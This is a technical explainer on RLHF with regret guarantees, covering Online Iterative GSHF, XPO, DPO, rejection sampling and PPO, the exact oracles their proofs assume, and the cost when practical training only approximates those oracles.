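# Online and iterative RLHF algorithms with regret guarantees: the oracles their proofs assume and the training that replaces them

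## Preference-based training, its regret guarantees and the oracles they assume

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The model answers a prompt twice, a person or another model marks the better answer, and an update makes answers of that kind more likely. Developers of chat assistants often repeat this in a cycle, using the updated model to write the responses for the next batch of comparisons. From 2023 on, a line of theoretical papers proved bounds on how many comparisons such a cycle needs before the model comes close to the best one attainable. The proofs assume that several training steps can be solved exactly on demand, and they do not count the computation this would take. A subroutine assumed in this way is called an oracle. The same papers also train real language models, using ordinary fine-tuning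 in place of the oracles.

### The training loop

The loop starts from a model pretrained on text and then fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the theory, a language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and the starting model is the reference policy, π₀. In each round, the learner draws a prompt and samples two responses, and an annotator labels the one they prefer. The learner adds the labelled pair to the dataset, computes a new policy from the whole dataset, and starts the next round with that policy.

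*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) states the protocol with one pair per round. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner collect a batch of m pairs before each update, which is closer to practice. The second paper reports that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 repeated the cycle about once a week, and that the data for Llama 2 consisted of 1.5 million existing comparisons plus roughly 1.4 million collected during these cycles.

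Offline RLHF trains on a fixed dataset with no new labels. The comparisons are informative only about responses similar to those in the dataset, so reward estimates become unreliable once the policy starts producing different ones. Collecting new comparisons between the current policy's own responses partly fixes this. But a learner that only samples from its current policy (passive exploration) will almost never show an annotator a response that the policy is very unlikely to give. Much of the theory is about how to explore more effectively than this.

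### From a preference label to a policy

Four formulas connect the label to the updated model. A toy case with one prompt x and only two possible responses, A and B, illustrates each one. The true reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the reference policy generates A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9.

The Bradley–Terry model links rewards to labels. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to

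P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The probability that annotators choose A depends only on the difference between the rewards. Here the difference is 0.2, so the probability is σ(0.2), or about 0.55. Maximum-likelihood estimation infers the reward difference from the labels. If A wins 55 of 100 comparisons, the difference that makes those labels most probable is log(55/45), or about 0.20. With many prompts and a parametric reward model, the method finds the parameters that maximise the sum of the log-probabilities of all the labels.

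A policy that simply maximised the estimated reward would answer A every time. Xiong and colleagues give two reasons why nobody wants this from a language model. The learned reward contains errors that a strong optimiser will exploit, and even a correct reward may be too narrow a goal: the surest way to score well on safety is to refuse every request. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference policy:

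J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The expectation is over prompts x and responses a sampled from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)). The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a small β lets π move far from π₀. The following comparison of three policies for the toy case uses β = 0.1, the value that Xiong and colleagues fix in their experiments.

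| Policy | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.420 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.600 | 2.303 | 0.370 |
| Gibbs policy | 0.45 | 0.490 | 0.408 | 0.449 |

Always answering A is worse than not training at all, since the penalty exceeds the gain in reward. The best policy is the one in the last row, and it has a closed form:

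π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x).

This is the Gibbs policy. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward / β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case, this multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.2 / 0.1), about 7.4, and raises A's probability from 10% to 45%. The same reward difference would raise it only to 12% at β = 1, but to more than 99.9% at β = 0.02. Depending on β, a preference that annotators express 55% of the time can therefore change the model very little or drastically. Z(x) has only two terms in the toy case, but for a language model it is a sum over every possible text.

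Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both the separate reward model and Z(x). Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gives r(x, a) = β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. For a pair with preferred response a⁺ and rejected response a⁻ it is

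−log σ( β log[π(a⁺ | x) / π₀(a⁺ | x)] − β log[π(a⁻ | x) / π₀(a⁻ | x)] ).

Substituting the toy case's Gibbs policy into the inner bracket gives 0.1 × (log 4.51 − log 0.61) = 0.2, the reward difference we started with. The loss is then 0.598 on a pair where A won and 0.798 on a pair where B won, which averages 0.688 at the true label frequencies. At the reference policy the average is log 2, or 0.693. Moving from 10% to 45% therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.005, which suggests how close to the minimum a training run must get before the algebra describes the model it produces.

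### Regret and sample complexity

Suppose the learner uses policy πₜ in round t, and let π⋆ be the policy with the highest objective. The regret after T rounds is the total shortfall:

Regret(T) = Σₜ [J(π⋆) − J(πₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

A learner that never left the reference policy in the toy case would lose 0.029 per round, or about 29 over a thousand rounds, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. A guarantee of order √T rules this out. Total regret may still grow, but the average shortfall per round falls like 1/√T, so the policies approach the optimum. If the bound's constant were one, reducing the average to 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds, and halving it again would take four times as many. A bound of order log T is much stronger. With the same constant, the average falls like log T / T, reaches 0.01 in about 650 rounds, and takes little more than twice as many rounds to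 halve again. Real bounds include constants that can be much larger than these numbers, and they usually hold with a stated high probability.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the optimum. Regret of order √T implies a sample complexity of order 1/ε², because the best of T policies is at least as good as their average. The converse does not hold, since a method may give poor responses throughout data collection and still end with a good policy. Several results on preference learning bound only sample complexity, so they guarantee the quality of one policy from the run but not of the others.

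In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context, picks one of K actions and observes the reward of that action alone. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) gives the optimal regret over T rounds as of order √(KT log(|Π|/δ)), where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Preference training fits this pattern, with the prompt as context and the response as action, except that the feedback compares two actions. But K would then be the number of possible responses, which is so large that the bound would be useless. The papers on language models therefore replace K with a measure of how much structure the problem has. Xiong and colleagues use the dimension d of a linear reward model. Xie and colleagues use a coverability coefficient, which is small when a single data distribution would cover the responses of every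 policy in the class reasonably well.

### Why theorists use oracles

The logarithm in front of |Π| makes it possible to learn with huge policy classes from a feasible amount of data, but it doesn't limit the computation required. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the earlier algorithms with optimal regret kept a weight for every policy and updated all of them in every round, so their running time grew in proportion to |Π|. This is impractical for neural networks, because the number of distinct networks grows exponentially with the number of neurons under any reasonable rounding of the weights.

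An oracle separates these two difficulties. The theorist assumes a subroutine that solves a standard optimisation problem over the class, and then counts only how much data the algorithm needs and how often it calls the subroutine. In *Taming the Monster* the oracle receives a list of contexts with a reward for every action and returns the policy with the highest total reward. The algorithm must still decide how to explore. Simple schemes that call the oracle once per round and explore uniformly at random have regret of order T^(2/3). If the constant is one, they need a million rounds to bring the average shortfall down to 0.01. Randomized UCB, from 2011, reached the optimal √T order but needed about T⁵ oracle calls, or 10¹⁵ for a thousand rounds. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the number of calls to the order of √(KT / log|Π|), which is a few dozen for a thousand rounds with ten actions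 and a moderately large class.

The case for building on an oracle without proving it efficient is partly empirical. In *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015) argue that such algorithms are immediately usable because many ordinary supervised learning methods approximate the oracle. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) add a theoretical reason in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*. Prediction with neural networks often works well in practice, although worst-case results make it look intractable. Theorists who assume that supervised learning can be done efficiently can therefore study the difficulty that exploration adds, instead of stopping at prediction because they can't prove it efficient.

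Later work on bandits assumed increasingly standard oracles. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, reduced contextual bandits to online regression, in which a learner predicts rewards as the data arrive. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) reached the optimal regret rate with offline regression, which fits a function to a fixed dataset. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph by Foster and Rakhlin, is organised around reducing decision making to estimation.

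Much of this older literature also covers what happens when the subroutine errs. In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) define an algorithm as oracle-efficient if it needs only polynomially many basic operations and oracle calls, and they allow their oracles to miss the optimum by a stated tolerance. For their algorithm VALOR, the tolerance is of order ε²/(MH³), with M hidden states and H steps. At ε = 0.1 and M = H = 10, this is about one in a million before constants, which is demanding but explicit. Beygelzimer and colleagues similarly show that if the regressors inside a k-class classifier have an average excess squared loss of q, the classifier's resulting excess error is at most √(2kq). With ten classes and q = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.045. The planning oracle of Xiong and colleagues and the minimisation step of Xie and colleagues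 have no such tolerance and are assumed to return the exact optimum.

Golowich and colleagues also criticize the whole approach because the choice of oracle is usually ad hoc. This matters because a guarantee is less informative when its oracle is less plausible. Almost every new algorithm for the problem they study assumes its own set of oracles, some much harder to approximate than others, and there is little basis for comparing them.

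### Optimism and why it seemed intractable

The classical method of exploration is optimism. The learner picks the most favourable of all the reward models consistent with the data so far and acts on it. It then either earns a high reward or gathers data that helps correct the model. In small problems, where all the states can be listed in a table, dynamic programming does this efficiently.

With large function classes, picking the most favourable model that the data allow requires searching a complicated set. OLIVE, an algorithm from 2017, uses this optimistic approach and is data-efficient in a broad family of reinforcement learning problems, but it enumerates candidate value functions and discards those that contradict the observations. Dann and colleagues proved that calls to standard oracles cannot replace OLIVE's enumeration unless P = NP. At the time, OLIVE was the only algorithm known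 to be data-efficient across such a broad family. Golowich and colleagues later showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that predicting well with a regression oracle is not enough for computationally efficient exploration in block Markov decision processes, where rich observations such as images conceal a small number of underlying states.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The negative results concern general environments or particular algorithms, and Golowich and colleagues note special cases that do reduce efficiently to regression. Text generation is a relatively easy environment because, if each token is an action, the next state is just the text so far with that token appended, so there are no hidden or random transitions to learn. Xie and colleagues use this property, together with the KL penalty, to turn optimism into a differentiable loss. The loss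 is still non-convex, so gradient descent may fail to find its minimum. That is a milder obstacle than a proof that no efficient method exists, but the theorem for their algorithm assumes that the learner finds the minimum.

### Online Iterative GSHF and XPO

Xiong and colleagues presented Online Iterative GSHF (Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback) in December 2023. For each comparison, it samples one response from each of two policies. The main agent is the Gibbs policy for the current maximum-likelihood reward model. The other policy, the enhancer, serves only to make the comparison informative. The learner chooses it to differ from the main agent where the data leave the reward most uncertain, while keeping β times its KL divergence from the main agent no larger than a measure of the information gained. The analysis assumes that the reward is a linear function of d known features. At least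 one round then produces a main agent within ε of the best policy, using on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors. Here γ is at most 1/4 and shrinks exponentially as the bound B on the size of the reward parameters grows. Ten features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1 give roughly 260,000 comparisons before constants. In the experiments, the main agent comes from iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds on fresh comparisons.

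XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization) followed in May 2024. Xie and colleagues optimise the policy directly, without a reward model. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. The learner then minimises the DPO loss on all pairs so far plus an exploration bonus with weight α, which lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy. This changes one line of code in online DPO. With a suitable α, on the order of C · log|Π| / ε² comparisons suffice, where C is the coverability coefficient, again up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the range of the rewards. The guarantee requires neither linear rewards nor a reference policy with good coverage, meaning one that already gives good responses often enough for passive sampling to find them. Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama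 3 model in three rounds, with a large batch of comparisons in each.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The theorems for these two algorithms assume the following conditions, several of which can hold only approximately when the policy is a neural network.

- After every round, the learner finds the reward model or policy in its class that fits all comparisons so far best. This is the maximum-likelihood oracle.
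- For any given reward model, the learner can compute the Gibbs policy exactly. Online Iterative GSHF needs this planning oracle in every round.
- The learner can measure how uncertain the reward of a response is and find the enhancer policy that maximises this uncertainty within the KL limit. A simpler variant of GSHF drops the search and assumes that an existing dataset already covers good responses.
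- In XPO, the learner reaches the global minimum of the DPO loss with the bonus added, at a value of α that depends on quantities such as the coverability coefficient.
- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and rewards lie in a bounded range. The model class also satisfies realizability, which means that it contains the true reward or the optimal policy, and for XPO no policy in the class may give a response a probability too far from the one the reference policy gives it.
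- The number of comparisons, and for GSHF the number of rounds as well, is as large as the theorem requires, and at the end the learner can tell which of its policies is the best.

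## Computing the optimal policy for a given reward

A reward model only scores responses, so the learner must also compute the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Online Iterative GSHF needs a new one in every round. Xiong and colleagues assume that one call to a planning oracle returns this policy, the Gibbs policy, exactly for any reward function r and every prompt x (Definition 1). They say they introduce this "policy improvement oracle" to defer the computational difficulty until they discuss implementations. They also define the policy class as the set of Gibbs policies for all the linear rewards under consideration, so it contains every output of the oracle. There is no such guarantee for the set of distributions that a transformer can represent.

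### The cost of an inexact policy

Write r⋆ for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one, π̂ for the Gibbs policy of r̂, and Ĵ for the objective J with r̂ in place of r⋆. Xiong and colleagues split the shortfall of π̂ against the best policy π⋆ as follows:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = E_π⋆[r⋆ − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r⋆] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)].

The two expectations are errors of the reward model, which more and better data can reduce. Lemma 2 shows that if π̂ is exactly the Gibbs policy, the bracket equals −β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂). This is never positive, so planning adds nothing to the shortfall. The lemma does not cover a policy that only approximates the Gibbs policy.

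A short calculation gives the price of missing it. Substituting r̂ = β log(π̂ / π₀) + β log Z, the rearranged Gibbs formula behind DPO, into the objective of an arbitrary policy π leaves

Ĵ(π) = β · E[log Z(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π̂).

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes at π = π̂. If training produces some other policy π̃, then the loss measured by the learned reward is

Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π̃) = β · KL(π̃ ‖ π̂).

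*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) derives the same identity as a special case of a 2022 result by O'Donoghue. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) applies it to the true reward, so a policy can be evaluated by how far it is from π⋆. In the toy case from the introduction, the reference policy is 0.294 nats from the Gibbs policy (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). Multiplying this by 0.1 gives 0.029, which matches the reference policy's shortfall in the objective.

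At β = 0.1, a policy that ends training at a KL divergence of 5 nats from the Gibbs policy has an objective 0.5 below the optimum, with rewards between 0 and 1. This is a large loss. Skipping training altogether loses at most 1, because no policy has an objective above 1 and the reference policy's is never below 0. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 would require a divergence of less than 1 nat, even with a perfect reward model. Yet over a response of 200 tokens, 5 nats averages only 0.025 per token. A policy can also reach 5 nats just by being too narrow. If it samples only from some set of responses, in the same proportions as the Gibbs policy, the divergence is log(1/p), where p is the probability the Gibbs policy gives to that set, so 5 nats corresponds to p = 0.7%.

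The loss measured by the true reward can be smaller, because the term −β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) offsets part of it and because an exact maximiser of a flawed reward model exploits the flaws more fully than an approximate one. A smaller β reduces the loss per nat of KL divergence, but it also moves the Gibbs policy further from π₀, so training has to change the policy more.

GSHF also relies on exactness when it explores, because the theorem requires π⋆ to be among the policies that the enhancer's KL limit allows. If the main agent is exact, this follows from the decomposition above, because π⋆ cannot be worse than π̂ and so β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) is at most the reward error. An inexact main agent adds β · KL(π̃ ‖ π̂) to that inequality, so it no longer follows that π⋆ lies within the limit.

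### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling comes closest to the definition of the practical substitutes. The learner draws a response from π₀ and keeps it with probability exp(−(R(x) − r(x, a)) / β), where R(x) is the highest reward any response to the prompt can earn. The kept responses are exact draws from the Gibbs policy, and the learner never has to compute Z. In the toy case, the learner keeps every A and 13.5% of the Bs, which is 22% of all draws. A makes up 45% of the kept responses.

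The method becomes wasteful when good responses are rare. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the gap between an average response and the best one is 1, and β is 0.1. The expected acceptance rate is then exp(−10), or about 0.000045, so the learner must draw about 22,000 candidates for each response it keeps, and each comparison requires two such responses.

RSO (Liu et al., 2023) uses rejection sampling to prepare data for DPO. It fits a reward model, samples responses approximately from that model's Gibbs policy, labels pairs of them with the same reward model and trains on the pairs with DPO. Implementations fix the number of candidates and the number of responses to keep, whatever the acceptance rate. When the rate is very low, the responses they keep can be far from the target distribution, and Xiong and colleagues warn that the trained model may then be worse than one trained with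 ordinary DPO.

Their remedy, multi-step RSO, starts with a large coefficient, which gives a distribution close to π₀, and lowers the coefficient in steps to β. Each step draws candidates from the previous step's distribution. In the example above, eleven steps bring the acceptance rate to about 40% per step. The method needs fewer candidates overall because it trains a model at each step and draws fresh candidates from it. Filtering one batch eleven times would gain nothing, since the eleven acceptance rates still multiply to exp(−10). Because the trained models are inexact, every step after the first starts from an approximation of the previous step's distribution.

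Xiong and colleagues' experiments used three steps, with coefficients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and 25,000 prompts each. For a gap of 1, the simple formula gives acceptance rates of 14% and 26% for the first two steps but about one in 800 for the last. The last rate is somewhat higher in practice because the gap narrows as the model improves. They report that their RSO implementation worked better with rejection coefficients between 0.5 and 3, while β in the DPO loss stayed at 0.1. The larger coefficients change the target considerably. In the toy case, rejection sampling with a coefficient of 0.5 would produce A 14% of the time, compared with 45% under the Gibbs policy for β = 0.1.

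The test used a 3-billion-parameter model and 77,000 comparisons. A 13-billion-parameter reward model served as the annotator, and its scores are the "gold reward" below. GPT-4 also compared each model with the DPO baseline on 100 prompts from the training distribution and 100 from a different dataset.

| Method | Gold reward | Mean response length | GPT-4 wins / losses / ties, familiar prompts | GPT-4 wins / losses / ties, other prompts |
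|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.15 | 241 | – | – |
| RSO | 2.25 | 275 | 36 / 30 / 34 | 25 / 21 / 54 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 240 | 37 / 24 / 39 | 35 / 14 / 51 |

Multi-step RSO also earned more gold reward than RSO at every KL divergence from the reference policy, so its gain did not come simply from moving further from that policy. Length does not explain the gain either, although reward models often favour longer answers. The 37 to 24 result on familiar prompts could be chance, but the 35 to 14 result is less likely to be. Multi-step RSO needed no new labels, yet a hybrid variant of GSHF that used 52,000 of its 77,000 labels on fresh responses reached 2.67, only slightly more. These results support repeated sampling and training against a learned reward, but they are weaker evidence that the procedure approximates the planning oracle, given the coefficients it used.

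### PPO and the unmeasured distance

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known algorithm for this step. It samples responses from the current policy, scores each one with r − β log(π / π₀), and updates the network's weights to raise the scores. The Gibbs policy maximises the expected score over all policies, so PPO has the correct objective. But Xiong and colleagues, who used DPO in their own experiments, describe PPO as much less stable than supervised fine-tuning and sensitive to hyperparameters and implementation details. PPO also needs a reward model, a reference model and a value network in memory, each of which may be as large as the model being trained.

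An unstable training run that stops early or collapses onto a few phrasings loses β · KL(π̃ ‖ π̂), like any other inexact policy, but the developer does not know how large this loss is because computing it requires Z. Estimating Z from samples of π₀ is difficult for the same reason as rejection sampling, because the average of exp(r / β) depends on responses that may turn up once in 22,000 draws.

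Comparisons between algorithms can still show which one gets closer to the Gibbs policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an algorithm that learns a value for each token, on the TL;DR and HH datasets. Across a range of KL coefficients, the two reached very similar reward at similar divergence from the starting model, and the remaining differences looked mostly like noise. By the identity above, two policies with equal reward and equal divergence from π₀ are also equally far from the Gibbs policy for a given β. The comparison therefore gives no sign that PPO was the worse planner, but it doesn't measure how far either policy was from the Gibbs policy, which could be 0.1 nats or 5 nats.

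Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, replaced PPO with a more stable loss. It penalises the squared gap between two responses' difference in reward and their difference in β log(π / π₀), where both responses are drawn from the current policy. The loss is zero at the Gibbs policy, where the two differences agree for every pair, so its value gives some indication of the remaining error. For small deviations, the shortfall from the optimum, β · KL(π̃ ‖ π̂), is about the mean squared gap divided by 4β. At β = 0.1, a typical gap of 0.1 means a shortfall of about 0.025. But because the pairs come from the current policy, the loss is also zero for the narrow policy described earlier, which falls short by 0.5 because it matches the Gibbs proportions only on a set of responses that holds 0.7% of the Gibbs policy's probability.

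### DPO in place of both oracles

DPO is meant to make a separate planning step unnecessary. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the policy's implied reward, β log(π / π₀), and the Gibbs policy for this reward is π itself. Minimising the DPO loss over all policies therefore fits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes its Gibbs policy in the same step. Xiong and colleagues cite this result, which they attribute to Azar and colleagues (2023), when they use DPO as the computational oracle in GSHF.

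The result holds only if training reaches the minimum of the loss, since a policy partway there is the Gibbs policy for some other reward. The policy class must also be able to express the Gibbs policy for the given reward. The original derivation assumes a tabular class, which can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyze what happens without this assumption. The rewards that a network's policies can imply are a small subset of all rewards. DPO finds the reward in this subset that best predicts the labels, weighting each pair of responses by how often the dataset compares them. These weights don't matter if the true reward is in the subset, but otherwise they affect which reward DPO finds, even with unlimited data.

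Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ because annotators usually prefer the first. This lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward. With β = 10, θ ends near 0.1 and the expected reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. Maximising the true objective within the same policy class would have moved θ to about −0.05 and raised the expected reward to 2.02.

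The KL identity explains the difference. When the class does not contain the Gibbs policy, a planner with the correct reward picks the policy that minimises β · KL(π ‖ π̂), the loss that matters. DPO instead minimises the error in predicting labels on the pairs in the data. The two criteria may disagree unless both errors can reach zero. Gopalan and colleagues prove their failure cases for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. Xiong and colleagues use β = 0.1 with rewards between 0 and 1, which is outside that regime, so the failure cases show that DPO can fail but not how often or how badly it does in practice.

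To determine π⋆, DPO also needs coverage, meaning that the data must be able to contain every response that π⋆ can give. Xiong and colleagues show that with unlimited data, DPO recovers the correct ratio between the probabilities of any two responses that the data can contain. The DPO loss does not constrain responses that never occur. Suppose the toy case has a third response, C, that appears in no comparison. A policy with 45% A, 55% B and no C then has the same DPO loss as one with 4.5% A, 5.5% B and 90% C. Random sampling provides coverage in theory when π₀ gives every response some probability, but a finite dataset will omit most of them. A planning oracle avoids this ambiguity because the reward model gives C a definite score, though that score may be wrong.

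Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response in each pair the higher probability. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the other response strongly enough. It fails in the toy case, where annotators prefer A but the Gibbs policy gives it only 45%. The DPO loss still has its minimum exactly at the Gibbs policy, as computed in the introduction, so the condition is not necessary for DPO to replace the planning oracle. It matters for someone who wants the preferred response to be the more probable one, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF does not guarantee this either. They also argue that weak gradients can stall DPO before it converges, which is a separate optimisation problem.

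They state the guarantee for their own method, a constrained variant of DPO, in a way that is more useful for the planning question. It has separate tolerances for what the policy class cannot express, for the finite sample, and for the distance between the trained policy and the best one in the class. Under a further condition on the preference probabilities, they bound that distance by the gap between the training loss and its minimum.

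Iterative DPO also requires choosing a reference policy for each round. Xiong and colleagues keep π₀ throughout and restart training from the initial model each time, as the oracle requires. They note that a concurrent variant uses the previous round's policy instead. If the reward estimate stays the same, each round of that variant multiplies the probabilities by exp(r / β) again, so three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β ≈ 0.033. In the toy case, those three rounds would raise the probability of A to 98% instead of 45%. The variant may well score higher on reward, but it moves toward a different policy from the one in the theorem.

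### When the reward and policy classes differ in capacity

Shi and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it. They first assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, so the comparison depends only on what the reward model and policy classes can represent. In their analysis, online DPO draws its comparisons from a distribution that can depend on the current policy. "Can" in the table means that they construct at least one case where the stated result occurs.

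| What the classes contain | Two-stage RLHF and DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | Both reach the optimum | Approximately follows the gradient of the true objective, with a suitable sampler |
| The true reward only | RLHF finds the best policy in its class; DPO can do worse | Can also do worse than RLHF |
| The optimal policy only | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse | – |
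| Neither, and both classes express the same rewards | Equal | Can beat both |
| Neither, and one class is more expressive | Either can win | – |

The second row matters most for the planning oracle. DPO does worse than RLHF there, even with fresh data from the sampler that Shi and colleagues use for the favourable result in the first row. The difference arises because RLHF plans in a separate step, which the result assumes finds the best policy in its class. Online sampling does help in the fourth row, where no policy can fit all the comparisons. The outcome then depends on which comparisons the loss emphasises, and online DPO puts the weight on responses that the current policy gives. The first-row result is also limited by its approximation to the true gradient. The error grows with the scale of the reward and with how badly the current policy fits that reward, and Shi and colleagues warn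 that training may even diverge.

They consider the first two rows more realistic than the third, because an optimal policy is often more complicated than the reward behind it. Their example is a response of two tokens. The part of the reward that concerns the first token depends on only k of d features, so a reward model has few parameters to estimate. The optimal policy's choice of first token also depends on what the reference policy is likely to write next. This adds an average over continuations to the quantity that must be learned, which makes almost all d parameters relevant. In this example, DPO turns the planning problem into a harder estimation problem rather than removing it.

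Even when both classes contain the truth, the two methods differ in how many comparisons they need. With n comparisons, and with the second token's parameters fixed at their true values, an efficient estimator reduces the reward model's error to order √(k log d / n), up to logarithmic factors. DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these bounds are about 0.03 and 0.1 before constants. The reward model's bound shrinks more slowly with n, so the two bounds cross at around a million comparisons and no longer show a difference between the methods beyond that point. An estimator that is slower to compute, which restricts the reward model to k features, has an error of order k log d / n and keeps the advantage over DPO at any sample size.

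Shi and colleagues tested these claims on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They weakened the policy class by freezing the first half of the network, and used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF then did better than online DPO, as expected from the second row. With the whole network trainable, they multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF's advantage grew with the scale, consistent with the error term in the first row. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models were more accurate than the rewards implied by DPO when data were scarce. The policy experiments used the squared loss described above for "RLHF" instead of PPO, so they provide little evidence about how much of its advantage would remain given PPO's instability.

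## Choosing which two responses to compare

The learner must also decide which two responses to show the annotator, and some pairs provide almost no information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Anything the responses share cancels out, so comparing two polite but inaccurate answers leaves the value of accuracy as uncertain as before. A lopsided pair is also uninformative, because its label is predictable. The information that one label gives about the reward difference is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.0066 for a reward gap of 5, so about 38 comparisons at that gap provide as much information as one comparison between equally good responses. The factor γ in GSHF's sample complexity is the same quantity at a gap of B.

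### Uncertainty when the features are known

Xiong and colleagues assume a linear reward, r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ(x, a) is a vector of d known features and θ holds the unknown weights. Each past comparison contributes the difference z between the feature vectors of its two responses. The matrix

M = λI + Σ z zᵀ, summed over past comparisons,

records how thoroughly the data have tested each direction in feature space, and the constant λ keeps M invertible. For a new pair whose features differ by v, the uncertainty is

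‖v‖ = √(vᵀ M⁻¹ v).

This is called the elliptical norm, because the vectors with a given uncertainty form an ellipse. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two candidate reward models can disagree about a new pair by at most ‖v‖ times the square root of their total squared disagreement on past pairs (plus a small term for λ).

Suppose there are two features, politeness and accuracy, and λ = 1. The learner has made 99 comparisons between responses that differ only by one unit of politeness and 3 between responses that differ only by one unit of accuracy. M is then diagonal with entries 100 and 4.

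| Difference between the next two responses | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty after one such comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness only: (1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.0995 |
| Accuracy only: (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| Both: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.404 | 0.375 |

One comparison on accuracy lowers the uncertainty about accuracy by 0.053. One on politeness lowers the uncertainty about politeness by 0.0005.

A learner that keeps choosing uncertain pairs soon runs out of them. With ten features, λ = 1 and differences of length at most one, a standard lemma implies that at most 228 comparisons in any sequence can have uncertainty above 0.5 when the learner makes them. For a threshold of 0.1, the limit is about 13,900.

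### The enhancer

GSHF pairs a response from the main agent, π¹, with one from the enhancer, whose own responses can be poor because the guarantee applies only to the main agent. To choose the enhancer, the learner measures how much a candidate policy π′ would reveal:

Γ(π′) = w · ‖φ(x, π′) − φ(x, π¹)‖, averaged over prompts.

Here φ(x, π′) is the average feature vector of the responses that π′ gives to x, and w is a width that depends on the number of features, the batch size and the desired confidence. The enhancer is the policy with the largest Γ among those that satisfy

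β · KL(π′ ‖ π¹) ≤ Γ(π′).

The set is never empty, because π¹ itself satisfies the constraint with zero on both sides.

To continue the example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (0, 1). The main agent gives them with probabilities 50%, 45% and 5%, and we set β = 0.1 and w = 0.5. If the learner only moves probability from B to A, the constraint allows A to reach about 72%, where Γ is 0.011. If it moves probability to C and keeps the ratio of A to B, C can reach about 79%, where Γ is 0.19. The enhancer will therefore usually answer C, because C tests accuracy and the main agent rarely gives it.

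The proof needs the exact maximiser for the second step of this chain:

J(π⋆) − J(π¹) ≤ Γ(π⋆) ≤ Γ(enhancer).

The first inequality follows from the planning section's decomposition of the shortfall, with the reward error measured in the elliptical norm. The second holds because π⋆ satisfies the constraint and the enhancer has the largest Γ of all policies that satisfy it. Each round adds the enhancer's direction to M, so Γ(enhancer) cannot stay large for many rounds, and the main agent must be close to optimal in some round.

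The theorem has no term for the error when the search falls short of the maximal Γ. If the search returned a policy with half the maximum, the bound on the main agent's shortfall would double, and the learner would need about four times as many comparisons to compensate. A policy chosen by another criterion might reach any fraction of the maximum, including zero, and the proof would then give no bound on the main agent's shortfall.

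### Estimating uncertainty in neural networks

The learner cannot compute M for a neural reward model because the model has no fixed list of features. Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem and note that practitioners use heuristics.

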